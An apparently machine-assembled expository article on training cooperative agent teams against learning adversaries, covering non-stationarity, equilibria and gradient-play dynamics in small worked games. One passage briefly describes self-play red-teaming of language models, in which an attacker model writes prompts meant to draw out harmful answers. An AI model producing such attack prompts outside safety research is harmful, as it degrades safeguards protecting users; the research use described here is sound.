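# Training a Team and Its Adversary at the Same Time: The Moving-Target Problem and Its Remedies

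## What does it mean to train a team and its adversary together?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, the agents are a team and learn to increase a reward they all share. Teams trained this way often do well in the conditions they trained in but badly when something works against them. One response is adversarial training, which adds another learner, the adversary, whose reward rises when the team's reward falls. The two sides then learn by playing against each other. This makes learning difficult because each side is part of the problem the other has to solve, and both keep changing.

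### The team's problem

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a test for cooperative teams based on small battles in the video game StarCraft II. On one of its maps, 2s3z, two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical enemy squad, and a separate agent controls each of the five friendly units.

The *state* is everything true of the battle at a given moment, such as the position and health of every unit. Each agent sees only an *observation*, which covers what lies within nine units of distance, so it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. Its *actions* are to move, to stop, or to attack an enemy within a range of six. The *reward* is a number shared by the whole squad, by default a sum of points for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action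 based on what the agent has observed. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The *value* of a set of policies is the average discounted total reward they earn.

The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a list of ingredients, which for long-running tasks comes to

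⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, γ⟩.

Here I is the set of agents, S the set of states, and Aᵢ the actions open to agent i. T gives the probability that a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) turns state s into state s′, and R(s, a) is the one reward that everybody receives. Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can get, and O gives their probabilities. Each agent remembers its own history hᵢ of actions and observations and acts by a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). The team's joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

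π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ).

Because the joint policy is a product of individual policies, each teammate samples its action separately, based on its own history, with no private signal to coordinate their choices. The team aims to maximise J(π), the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ).

Training a team is hard even without an adversary. Amato notes that an optimal policy for a single controller that sees the full state can be found in polynomial time, while solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. Most practical methods therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's history, but each finished policy may depend only on its own agent's history.

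### Adding an adversary

The adversary now has its own policy, μ, and chooses an action b at every step. The next state and the team's reward depend on both a and b, and the value becomes J(π, μ). The adversary's reward is the team's with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, study a version with one adversary in which every player sees the full state. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, allow several players on both sides.

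When the team's policies π are fixed, the team is part of the adversary's environment, like the terrain. The adversary then faces an ordinary learning problem with one learner, called the *induced problem*. A policy μ that minimizes J(π, μ) is a *best response* to π. Likewise, when μ is fixed, the team's best response is a joint policy that maximizes J(π, μ).

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no single player gains by changing alone. For every teammate i with an alternative policy πᵢ′, and every alternative μ′ for the adversary,

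J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ, μ) ≤ J(π, μ) ≤ J(π, μ′),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other teammates' policies. The word "alone" has consequences for teams. Say two units must fire at the same enemy to kill it, enemy A is worth 2 points and enemy B is worth 1. If both fire at B, neither gains by switching to A without the other, so the pair satisfies its half of the Nash condition while earning half of what it could. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) makes this point in general form: the Nash condition ignores joint changes of plan by teammates. A team game can have equilibria of quite different quality, and the best of them for the team is called the team-maxmin equilibrium.

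*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short against an opponent that knows how to punish it. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games*, define it for two-player zero-sum games as the equilibrium value minus what the policy earns against a best response. For a team the natural counterpart is

e(π) = v* − min over μ of J(π, μ),

with v* the value of the team-maxmin equilibrium. A stripped-down battle shows how it works. The squad moves as one, left or right, the attacker guards one side, and the squad scores 1 if it finds the unguarded side and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium both toss a fair coin and the squad averages 0.5. A squad that goes left 70% of the time also averages 0.5 against a coin-tossing attacker, so nothing looks wrong. But a best-responding attacker always guards left and holds it to 0.3. Its exploitability is 0.2.

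In a game like SMAC, nobody can compute that minimum exactly, so researchers estimate it by training. *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on decision-tree policies, freezes the team, trains a new opponent against it until learning levels off, and records how much more reward the new opponent earns than the current one. The baseline is therefore the current opponent's reward, not the equilibrium value. The measured gain can only err on the low side, because a new opponent that learns badly makes the team look safer than it is.

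### Three kinds of adversary

Research papers use "adversary" for at least three arrangements, which differ in what the adversary controls.

An **outside opponent** has its own units and actions, like the enemy squad in SMAC, although that squad does not learn. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) uses a modified SMAC in which learning agents control both squads and train at the same time. In *HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025), low wheeled rovers faced four-legged robots in simulated sumo matches. The rovers learned to go for the robots' legs, and the legged robots in turn learned to drag the rovers out of the ring.

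A **compromised teammate** is an adversary inside the team. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a hidden type at the start of an episode, 0 for cooperative and 1 for adversarial. The adversary replaces every action that a type 1 agent picks with its own choice. The other agents must infer from behaviour which teammates to trust, a problem that an outside opponent does not pose. Most such work assumes that the adversary minimises the team's reward. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) drops that assumption, since a faulty or hijacked robot may pursue some other goal.

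A milder variant lets the adversary override only some actions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, formalise it as a Dec-POMDP with an attack budget K. At each step the team chooses its joint action a. The attacker receives the state, that action and the number k of attacks still left, and returns a joint action â that may differ from a. The environment then moves, and pays out, according to â. Over a whole episode the attacker must respect

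Σₜ Σᵢ 1[âᵢₜ ≠ aᵢₜ] ≤ K,

where the bracket counts 1 for each action changed, so overriding two units in one step uses up two attacks. In their experiments the attacker learns only whom to hit and when. A fixed rule does the rest, making the victim take the action that its own value estimates rank lowest.

Yuan and colleagues prove that when the team is frozen, choosing the best victims is a standard single-agent problem with state (s, k) and reward −R. They also prove that the team faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP when the attacker is frozen and does not randomise.

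Even a small attack budget can sharply lower a team's win rate. On the 2s3z map, a squad trained with QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams, won 92.8% of its battles when it was not attacked. Random attacks reduced that to 78.8%. Learned attackers reduced it to 26.7% with a budget of K = 8, and to under 3% with K = 14.

An **attacker that writes inputs** produces what the defender observes. It does not act in a shared world or override anything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this arrangement to language models, with one model playing both roles. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the defender replies, and a separate reward model scores the exchange. Strictly, this is a two-player game rather than a team game because the defender has no teammates, but it raises the same question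 of what happens when both sides learn.

Results from one arrangement are weak evidence about another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and found that teams that withstood noise in all agents' actions could still fail when noise affected a single agent's observations.

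### Why the adversary should learn

A simpler approach is to write one good opponent by hand and train the team against it. SMAC uses a hand-written opponent, but a test in *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight re-creation of the benchmark, suggests that this opponent offers little opposition. On three maps, with the same random seed, enemy units behaved identically at every difficulty setting, and agents acting at random earned the same reward at each setting to at least ten decimal places. The enemy units appear to follow a single scripted order for the entire battle, which is to advance on a point and attack.

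A team trained against such an enemy becomes specialized to it. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained squads in SMAX, a related set of battles, until they won almost every time against the default opponent. When the opponent's strategy changed, the squads' win rates collapsed. Training against several strategies gave limited help. Squads trained this way won about 60% of battles against those strategies and roughly 20% against new ones. These opponents react to the squad but do not learn, so the experiment shows the weakness but does not test whether training against a learning adversary fixes it.

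*Learning to Contest* (2026) comes closer to a test. Its teams must share fairly while one member may free-ride. It measures how far a best-responding free-rider can get ahead, where a score of 1 means hardly at all. The score was 1.8 to 2.2 against teams trained with a static free-rider, but only about 1.2 to 1.5 against teams trained with one that was learning too.

The SMAC results of Yuan and colleagues are more mixed. They compared squads trained against one learning attacker with squads trained against random attacks. When both later faced strong attackers, the squads trained against the learning attacker did better on four of six maps (56.1% versus 48.3% on 2s3z, with wide error margins) and worse on the other two. With no attacker, they also won less often than plain QMIX on five of the six maps.

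### Three training schedules

A designer who chooses a learning adversary must also decide when the team and the adversary each update. Peterson and colleagues include three options for this in their robot framework, which recur throughout the field.

With a *fixed adversary*, μ stays constant and only the team learns. The team faces the same induced problem throughout training, so this schedule is the easiest to run and the most prone to the overfitting just described.

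In *alternating training*, which Peterson and colleagues call "leapfrog", one side freezes while the other learns for a set number of steps, and then they swap. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) writes the procedure as a pair of problems for a single agent whose observations the adversary distorts. In the notation used here they are:

- adversary's turn: find μ that minimises J(π, μ), with π fixed;
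- team's turn: find π that maximises J(π, μ), with μ fixed.

Each turn is an ordinary learning problem, but earlier methods of this kind needed twice as many training steps. The length of a turn can be chosen. Each side learns something close to a best response to a frozen opponent if turns last until learning levels off, but alternating training is almost the same as updating both sides at once if each turn is a single update.

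In *simultaneous training*, the team's current policy π and the adversary's current policy μ play a batch of episodes, and both sides then update from that batch. The opponent is never frozen, so by the time the team has adjusted to the μ that generated the batch, the adversary has already moved to another. Kazari and Dán train their teams and compromised teammates this way. In their robot contests, Peterson and colleagues found that alternating training generally gave stable learning curves. They describe simultaneous training as less stable in theory, though it also produced usable policies.

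## Why does each side's learning make the other's strategy obsolete?

The rules of a game stay the same throughout training. In SMAC, for example, a Stalker's shot does as much damage in the last episode as in the first. But the results of the team's actions also depend on the adversary's current strategy, which simultaneous training changes with every batch.

### The induced problem written out

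Suppose that both sides see the state s and act on it alone. (If they act on histories, the same argument works with histories in place of states.) Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that s leads to s′ when the team plays the joint action a and the adversary plays b, and let R(s, a, b) be the team's reward. The adversary picks b with probability μ(b | s). The team has no say in b, so what it experiences is an average over the adversary's choices:

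P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

R_μ(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) R(s, a, b).

These two functions make up the team's induced problem. Because μ appears in both formulas, updating μ generally changes both where the team's actions lead and what rewards they bring. For example, if an enemy squad learns to retreat, an order to advance now leads to a chase instead of a fight.

The adversary is in the same position. Its transitions and rewards are averages over a, weighted by π(a | s), so they can change whenever a teammate updates.

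A learner's results can therefore change even when its own strategy hasn't. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that this removes the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms, which assume a fixed environment. In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) attribute the instability to the learning algorithm rather than the game. It would disappear if every agent stopped updating.

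### How far a small update can move the value

It seems natural to hope that a small update to the adversary does little harm. How little depends on how long the game lasts.

Let rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let the adversary move from μ to μ′ so that in every state

Σ_b |μ(b | s) − μ′(b | s)| ≤ ε.

This sum is the L1 distance between the two policies in that state. Moving half a percentage point of probability from one action to another gives an L1 distance of 0.01, because one probability falls by 0.005 and the other rises by 0.005.

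Now hold the team's policy fixed and let D be the largest change in the value of any state. Three effects contribute to it:

- The immediate reward changes by at most ε, since no reward is larger than 1 in size.
- The probabilities of the next states change by at most ε in total. No state's value exceeds 1/(1−γ) in size, so this contributes at most γε/(1−γ).
- The next state's own value has also changed, by at most D, which counts for γD after discounting.

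Adding them up gives

D ≤ ε + γε/(1−γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives

D ≤ ε/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how long the change keeps acting, and the other reflects how much value is at stake each time. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, while values range from −100 to 100. The bound therefore does not rule out that an adversary could move the team's value by half its range by shifting half a percentage point of probability. With γ = 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of 1 in a range from −10 to 10.

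The bound is somewhat pessimistic. It is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard bound on the error in a value estimate when the model behind it is slightly wrong. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof overstates the error because it counts the same misplaced probability again at every step. For the numbers above, the paper's exact worst case is about 67 instead of 100.

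They also construct a two-state example that reaches the worst case, and it translates easily into a game. The team starts in a good state, where it receives a reward of 1 per step. At any step the adversary can spring a trap, which makes the reward −1 on that step and every later one. If the adversary never springs it, the team's value is 100. If the adversary springs it with probability 0.005 per step, the value falls to about 33, because even this small probability gives the adversary about a 39% chance of springing the trap within 100 steps.

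A team's value can collapse after a tiny change in its opponent, even if the team has stopped learning. But the bound is a ceiling for the worst game and the worst policy, and many updates to μ will hardly matter. It also limits the change in one fixed policy's value, and that value can change without changing which policy is best. In the trap game, for example, the team's value drops by two thirds, but its best response stays the same because it has no decisions to make. In general, a team that keeps its old best response loses at most twice the bound compared with switching to the new one, as Lobel and Parr show for learning in an inaccurate model.

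Keeping up with another agent's changing policy can be hard even when that agent is cooperative. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner whose partner shares its reward but keeps changing policy. The learner knows the rules of the game and sees the partner's past policies. Its *regret* is its total shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight. If the partner's changes, measured as above by the largest L1 distance over all states, shrink at a suitable rate as the number of episodes T grows, the paper's algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. If the changes do not shrink, achieving this is computationally hard, assuming that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard.

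### Two guards and an intruder

A small game shows how each side's best response changes when the other side changes its strategy. Two guards and an intruder each choose door 0 or door 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team scores 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. The game is zero-sum and lasts a single step.

At first the intruder picks door 0 with probability 0.9. The guards learn to go to door 0 together and score 0.9 on average. The intruder then learns to pick door 0 with probability only 0.1. The table gives the guards' average score before and after this change, along with the average a learner would compute from records drawn equally from both periods.

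| Guards' choice | Intruder at door 0 with probability 0.9 | Intruder at door 0 with probability 0.1 | Half the records from each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at door 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both at door 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One at each door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guards' success has flipped the best joint choice. If they had not learned to guard door 0 so reliably, the intruder would have had less reason to leave it. Once they follow it to door 1, the intruder has a reason to go back. The next section discusses whether such a chase ever ends.

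How quickly a strategy goes out of date depends on how much it relied on the opponent's habits. Even a small update can change the best response. If the intruder's probability of choosing one option falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the guards' best choice flips, although guards who ignore the change lose only 0.02. Two guards who each toss a fair coin score 0.25 whatever the intruder does, so no update to the intruder can change their score.

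### Stale experience

The last column of the table shows a practical problem. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use experience replay, which means they store past episodes and train on random samples of them. This reduces the amount of new data they need. Old episodes are as informative as new ones in a fixed environment, but they may not be when other agents are also learning. In the survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) warn that the memory may hold experiences that are no longer relevant, which makes learning worse.

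In the two-guards game, we can calculate how far outdated records mislead the guards. Let f be the share of records that date from before the intruder's switch, and assume it is the same for each door. The average success rate in the records is then 0.1 + 0.8f for door 0 and 0.9 − 0.8f for door 1. Shortly after the switch, when f = 0.9, these averages are 0.82 and 0.18, but the true rates are 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are equal at f = 0.5 and favour door 1, the right choice, only when f falls below that. If the memory holds 5,000 episodes and drops the oldest as new ones arrive, the averages favour the wrong door for 2,500 episodes, by which time the intruder may have switched again.

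The records stay accurate, since two guards at door 0 against an intruder at door 0 will always score 1. They mislead because the learner averages over the intruder's choices without recording them, which mixes results from two different intruders. Recording the intruder's choice would separate those results, though the guards would still have to guess which door comes next. Centralised critics and replay corrections, discussed later, build on related ideas.

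### Each guard is a moving target for the other

So far, a single controller has moved both guards. In decentralised training, each guard learns its own policy, so each must also adapt to changes in the other's behaviour, even when the intruder isn't learning.

If both guards are at door 0 and the intruder always picks door 1, the team scores 0. If one guard moves to door 1 alone, the guards are split and the team still scores 0, so neither guard gains by moving. The intruder can't gain by moving either. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the worst possible one for the team, since the guards would score 1 every time if they moved together.

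If the intruder is frozen at the point where it picks door 0 with probability 0.1, a guard that moves to door 1 alone gives up the 0.1 that the guards still score at door 0 and gains nothing. If its partner picks door 1 with probability q, going to door 1 scores 0.9q and staying at door 0 scores 0.1(1−q), so the guard should move only if q is above 0.1. It should stay if its partner tries door 1 5% of the time, but move if that rises to 15%. Alternating training freezes the adversary, which removes the changes the adversary causes, but each guard's best choice can still change as its partner learns.

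Quick learning does not solve the moving-target problem. Vidal and Durfee (1998), in *The Moving Target Function Problem in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a game in which two agents each want to pick the same action as the other. If they start with different actions and both learn perfectly, each switches to what the other just did, so they keep swapping actions and never agree. If one of them kept its action instead, the other would match it at the next step. In their formula for an agent whose partner learns perfectly, the agent's expected error falls faster the less often it changes its own wrong choices.

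Their more general model, which makes some simplifying assumptions about how choices change, estimates how much error a moving target causes. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions, never abandons a correct choice, and corrects 30% of its wrong choices at each step. Against a fixed target, its errors would die out. If the correct action changes with probability 0.2 per step, the agent ends up wrong 44% of the time, however long it trains. In a version with two learners, the final error stays low as long as at least one of them rarely changes the other's correct answer. That condition fits two robots working in different corners of a warehouse reasonably well, but it does not fit a team and its adversary, because the adversary earns its reward by making the team's current answer wrong.

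### How the problem got its name

The single-agent model of reinforcement learning does not allow for a second learner. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the model can include other agents only as part of the environment, so their behaviour must be fixed. Markov games, which Littman adopted from game theory, give each agent its own actions and goal. In a later essay, *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that the idea came from a video game called "sumo". Players need some random behaviour to fake out their opponents, but Q-learning, the standard single-agent method, could not produce it.

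Littman's alternative, minimax Q-learning, values each state by the expected reward a player can guarantee against any opponent. This value depends only on the game, so it doesn't change as the opponent learns. However, the player misses the extra reward it could have gained by exploiting a weak opponent.

Vidal and Durfee's 1998 title already contains the phrase "moving target". Their longer paper, *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, defines the moving target function problem as working out what happens to an agent's error when other agents' learning keeps changing that agent's correct behaviour. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) calls multi-agent environments "inherently non-stationary" because the other agents are free to learn and adapt. Li and colleagues wrote what sounds like the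 opposite two decades later, but the disagreement is mostly verbal, since without learning there would be nothing to adapt to.

Their 2002 article *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* refers to "learning a moving target" and identifies a flaw in earlier algorithms, which may settle on a policy that is wrong for the actual opponents or never settle at all. It introduced WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), a remedy that varies the learning rate.

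Surveys then made the term standard. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses "moving target problem" as another name for non-stationarity and cites a 2017 survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues. The 2026 paper adds that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, which gives the first a reason to change in turn.

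### Two problems that look similar

People who work on deep Q-learning also speak of a moving target, and they often mean something else. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, by pulling the estimate towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The same network estimates the second term, so each update also shifts the number the network is learning to predict. This can make training unstable. A common remedy is a target network, a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while and supplies the second term.

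That difficulty arises with a single agent in a fixed environment, where the correct values never change and only the learner's estimates of them fluctuate. It cannot arise in the two-guards game, because the game ends after one step and there is no next state to estimate. The best choice still changes, and a target network would not help the guards with that.

Environments also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's learning, as when motors wear out or customers' tastes change. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) studies environments that differ from one episode to the next, and bounds the change in a fixed policy's performance by the changes in transitions and rewards, much as above. The bound is the same whatever causes these changes, but the cause affects what to do about them. A motor wears at the same pace whether or not the controller improves, whereas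 the intruder leaves door 0 because the guards are there. If the guards stopped learning, the intruder would find its best response and stop changing its strategy too.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another survey, stresses that an adversary's changes come from a learning process, so a learner cannot average them away as it could random noise. For the same reason, the changes are partly predictable, at least in principle, and methods that model the opponent try to exploit this.

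### The changing opponent as a curriculum

A changing opponent might also help the team learn. An adversary that keeps finding new weaknesses could automatically adjust the training as the team improves, much as a teacher changes the exercises for a pupil. Hill (2025) takes this position in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, calling the constant change "a desirable feature for open-ended learning".

Hill's game takes place on a board 10 lanes wide and 30 tiles deep. Four defenders with different roles (a mage, a healer, a tank and a sharpshooter) stand at one end and can move only sideways. The attacker has no body on the board and acts only by spending energy to create enemy units. It chooses each unit's lane, health, speed, damage and other traits, and stronger units require disproportionately more energy. The units march down their lanes by a fixed rule. An episode ends when a unit reaches the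 defenders' baseline or any defender dies, so the defenders can only postpone defeat. The defenders share one policy, which learns at the same time as the attacker's. Hill ran the training 100 times, with 500 episodes in each run.

After training, episodes lasted 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random. Hill also counted how often four tactics appeared. In 94% of episodes the attacker flanked, creating units on both edges of the board almost at once, and in 98% it sent units in tandem, one behind the other. The defenders spread out across lanes in 93% of episodes and gathered in one lane in 81%. With random players, none of these rates exceeded 11%.

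To test whether mutual learning produced these tactics, Hill then trained each side against an opponent that always acted at random. The tactics mostly did not appear. These defenders spread out in 13% of episodes and gathered in 9%, and the attacker flanked in 14% and used tandems in 21%. Hill concludes that the arms race produces sophisticated play.

Defenders trained against the random attacker survived 216 steps, more than eleven times as long as random defenders facing the same kind of attacker, so they had learned a good deal. But they had little reason to learn to spread out, because that attacker rarely flanks. The experiment compares a learning opponent with a random one, so it cannot separate the benefit of an opponent that changes from the benefit of one that is competent. The defenders might have learned the same tactics against a skilled attacker whose strategy no longer changed.

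Hill reports no matches between the defenders and attackers they had not trained with, so whether the defenders became more robust remains unknown. The free-riding experiments in *Learning to Contest*, described earlier, come closer to answering that question because they tested the finished teams with a best-responding free-rider. Hill also counts tactics loosely. For instance, any unit created in a lane where another appeared one step before counts as a tandem, whatever their traits. Hill describes survival times that dip when the attacker finds a new trick and recover when the defenders answer it, but the published curve is an illustration, not data from an actual run. Hill acknowledges that 500 episodes is short.

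Hill also argues that the cycle protects against forgetting, since the attacker can return to any tactic that the defenders have stopped preparing for. The two-guards game suggests that this could be true when defenders can see the attack coming. The guards choose blindly, so getting better at door 1 means getting worse at door 0, and they build up no skill from one cycle to the next. Hill's defenders can see the approaching units, so a single policy can learn to gather the defenders when threats come down one lane without forgetting to spread them out when threats appear on both edges.

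## Does simultaneous training settle down?

The two-guards game is small enough to follow the learning step by step. Suppose both sides update at once by *gradient play*, in which every learner shifts its probabilities slightly after each round in the direction that raises its own expected score. Whether play settles depends on whether the guards can base their choices on a shared coin toss.

### Guards who share a coin

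If one coin decides for both guards, they always go to the same door and act as a single player. Say they choose door 0 with probability ½ + a and the intruder chooses it with probability ½ + c, so that a and c measure how far each side leans towards door 0. The team's expected score is

J = (½ + a)(½ + c) + (½ − a)(½ − c) = ½ + 2ac.

The only equilibrium is a = c = 0, where both sides toss fair coins and the team averages ½. Elsewhere, raising a changes the score at rate 2c, and raising c changes it at rate 2a. The guards push the score up and the intruder pushes it down, so

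da/dt = 2c, dc/dt = −2a.

Under these equations, a² + c² changes at rate 4ac − 4ac = 0, so both sides circle the equilibrium and never get closer to it.

Real training moves in steps, and each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it lands slightly outside it. With a step size of 0.1, a becomes a + 0.2c and c becomes c − 0.2a, which multiplies a² + c² by 1.04. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.04, or about 2%, per step until the probabilities reach 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

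A small change to the algorithm reverses this. The *extra-gradient* method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. In this game, with the same step size, it shrinks the distance by about 2% a step. *Optimistic* gradient methods get a similar effect without the trial step, by extrapolating from the last two gradients. Both methods bring the policies themselves to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts. Fast convergence is not guaranteed in general. Optimistic multiplicative weights, a related method that rescales probabilities instead of adding to them, can be arbitrarily slow to converge, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025).

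### Why averages can settle when play does not

Over a full lap of the circle, a and c both average to zero, so the average policy is exactly the equilibrium, even though neither side ever plays it.

This holds well beyond circles, and the reason is regret, the hindsight shortfall from the previous section. Suppose that over many rounds the team's average regret is r₁, the adversary's is r₂, and the average score is V. Write π̄ and μ̄ for the two sides' average policies. No fixed team policy would have beaten V + r₁ against the adversary's record of play. The score is linear in the adversary's probabilities, so playing against that record is the same as playing against μ̄. The mirror image holds for the adversary, which gives

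max over π of J(π, μ̄) ≤ V + r₁ and min over μ of J(π̄, μ) ≥ V − r₂.

The gap between the two left-hand sides is therefore at most r₁ + r₂. If both regrets shrink to zero, neither side can gain by deviating from the averages in the limit, so the averages approach an equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits this argument to Freund and Schapire (1999). It adds that under standard algorithms, whose total regret grows like √t, the averages converge at a rate of 1/√t.

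*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves the same split in a setting closer to neural networks, where each player adjusts parameters that indirectly determine its probabilities. From suitable starting points, play repeats the same loop forever, while the time averages of the probabilities and scores converge to their equilibrium values.

In deep learning, a designer normally deploys the last policy, which may be anywhere on the loop. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that averaging policies is easy when each is a table of probabilities but less simple in practical applications. For instance, averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour.

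Teams pose a second problem, because the argument requires the score to be linear in each side's whole policy. Suppose two guards spend half of training together at door 0 and half together at door 1. Averaged jointly, their play is as good as flipping one shared coin to choose a door for both. But averaging each guard's policy separately is equivalent to having each guard flip their own fair coin, so they often end up at different doors.

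### Guards who toss their own coins

Now let each guard decide alone, as in decentralised execution. Guard i chooses door 0 with probability ½ + aᵢ, and the score becomes

J = ¼ + a₁a₂ + c(a₁ + a₂).

Three fair coins still form an equilibrium, now worth ¼. The new term, a₁a₂, rewards the guards for leaning the same way, so once one guard leans towards a door, the other gains by leaning towards it too. Gradient play gives

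da₁/dt = a₂ + c, da₂/dt = a₁ + c, dc/dt = −(a₁ + a₂).

Subtracting the first two equations shows that any difference between the guards dies out. The sum of their leanings, s = a₁ + a₂, follows

ds/dt = s + 2c, dc/dt = −s.

The eigenvalues of this pair of equations are (1 ± i√7)/2. The imaginary part means that play rotates, and the sign of the real part gives the direction of drift. It is positive here, so play spirals outward even in continuous time, where guards with a shared coin would stay on their circle. With a step size of 0.1, the growth factor is √1.12, or about 6% a step on average. (The quantity s² + sc + 2c², a stretched version of squared distance, grows by exactly 12% every step.)

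The table shows one run in which both guards start out slightly favouring door 0. If an update would take a probability below 0 or above 1, the probability stops at 0 or 1.

| Step | Each guard's probability of door 0 | Intruder's probability of door 0 | Team's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.480 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.619 | 0.458 | 0.254 |
| 3 | 0.627 | 0.434 | 0.249 |
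| 10 | 0.618 | 0.247 | 0.204 |
| 20 | 0.320 | 0.221 | 0.383 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.667 | 0.326 |
| 31 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After step 31 the strategies stop changing. Both guards always go to door 1 and the intruder always goes to door 0, which is the scoreless equilibrium from the previous section with the doors swapped. So simultaneous training did settle down in this run, and a flat training curve would have looked like convergence. But this equilibrium is fragile. If one guard still tried door 0 one time in a hundred, its partner would gain by trying it as well, and both guards would start to shift away from always choosing door 1.

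Looking ahead does not help the guards the way it helped players with one coin per side. With the same step size, extra-gradient still moves play outward by about 4.5% a step, and no other step size makes play spiral inward.

The outward push has a general cause. Each player's expected score is linear in its own probabilities, so the player's gradient does not depend on them. The real parts of the eigenvalues therefore add up to zero. With a shared coin, they are all zero, so training follows a circle. With separate coins, the difference between the guards shrinks at rate 1, so the other two real parts must add up to +1.

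### What the shared coin is worth

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses the same game with pennies in place of doors. The guards can guarantee themselves ½ with a shared coin, but only ¼ without one. If they independently choose door 0 with probabilities x and y, an intruder who knows these probabilities can limit them to the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). Since the doors are interchangeable, we can assume that xy is the smaller, which means x + y ≤ 1. Then xy is at most x(1 − x), which never exceeds ¼. The guards achieve ¼ if each flips a separate fair coin.

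This best guarantee for independent teammates defines the *team-maxmin equilibrium*, which von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced. The team's half of it is a set of separate policies that attains

v* = max over π₁, …, πₙ of min over μ of J(π₁ × … × πₙ, μ).

Von Stengel and Koller proved that any such set belongs to a Nash equilibrium and that no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff, as *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) summarises. In the two-guards game, this equilibrium is the fair-coin equilibrium, which gradient play spirals away from.

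Unlike in two-player zero-sum games, it now matters which side commits first. If the intruder commits first, its best choice is to flip a fair coin, and the guards can then average ½ by both going to door 0. If the guards commit first, they get ¼. If the sides instead take turns finding exact best responses, with the guards optimising jointly, the score is at least ½ after each of the guards' turns and at most ¼ after each of the intruder's turns, so it never settles.

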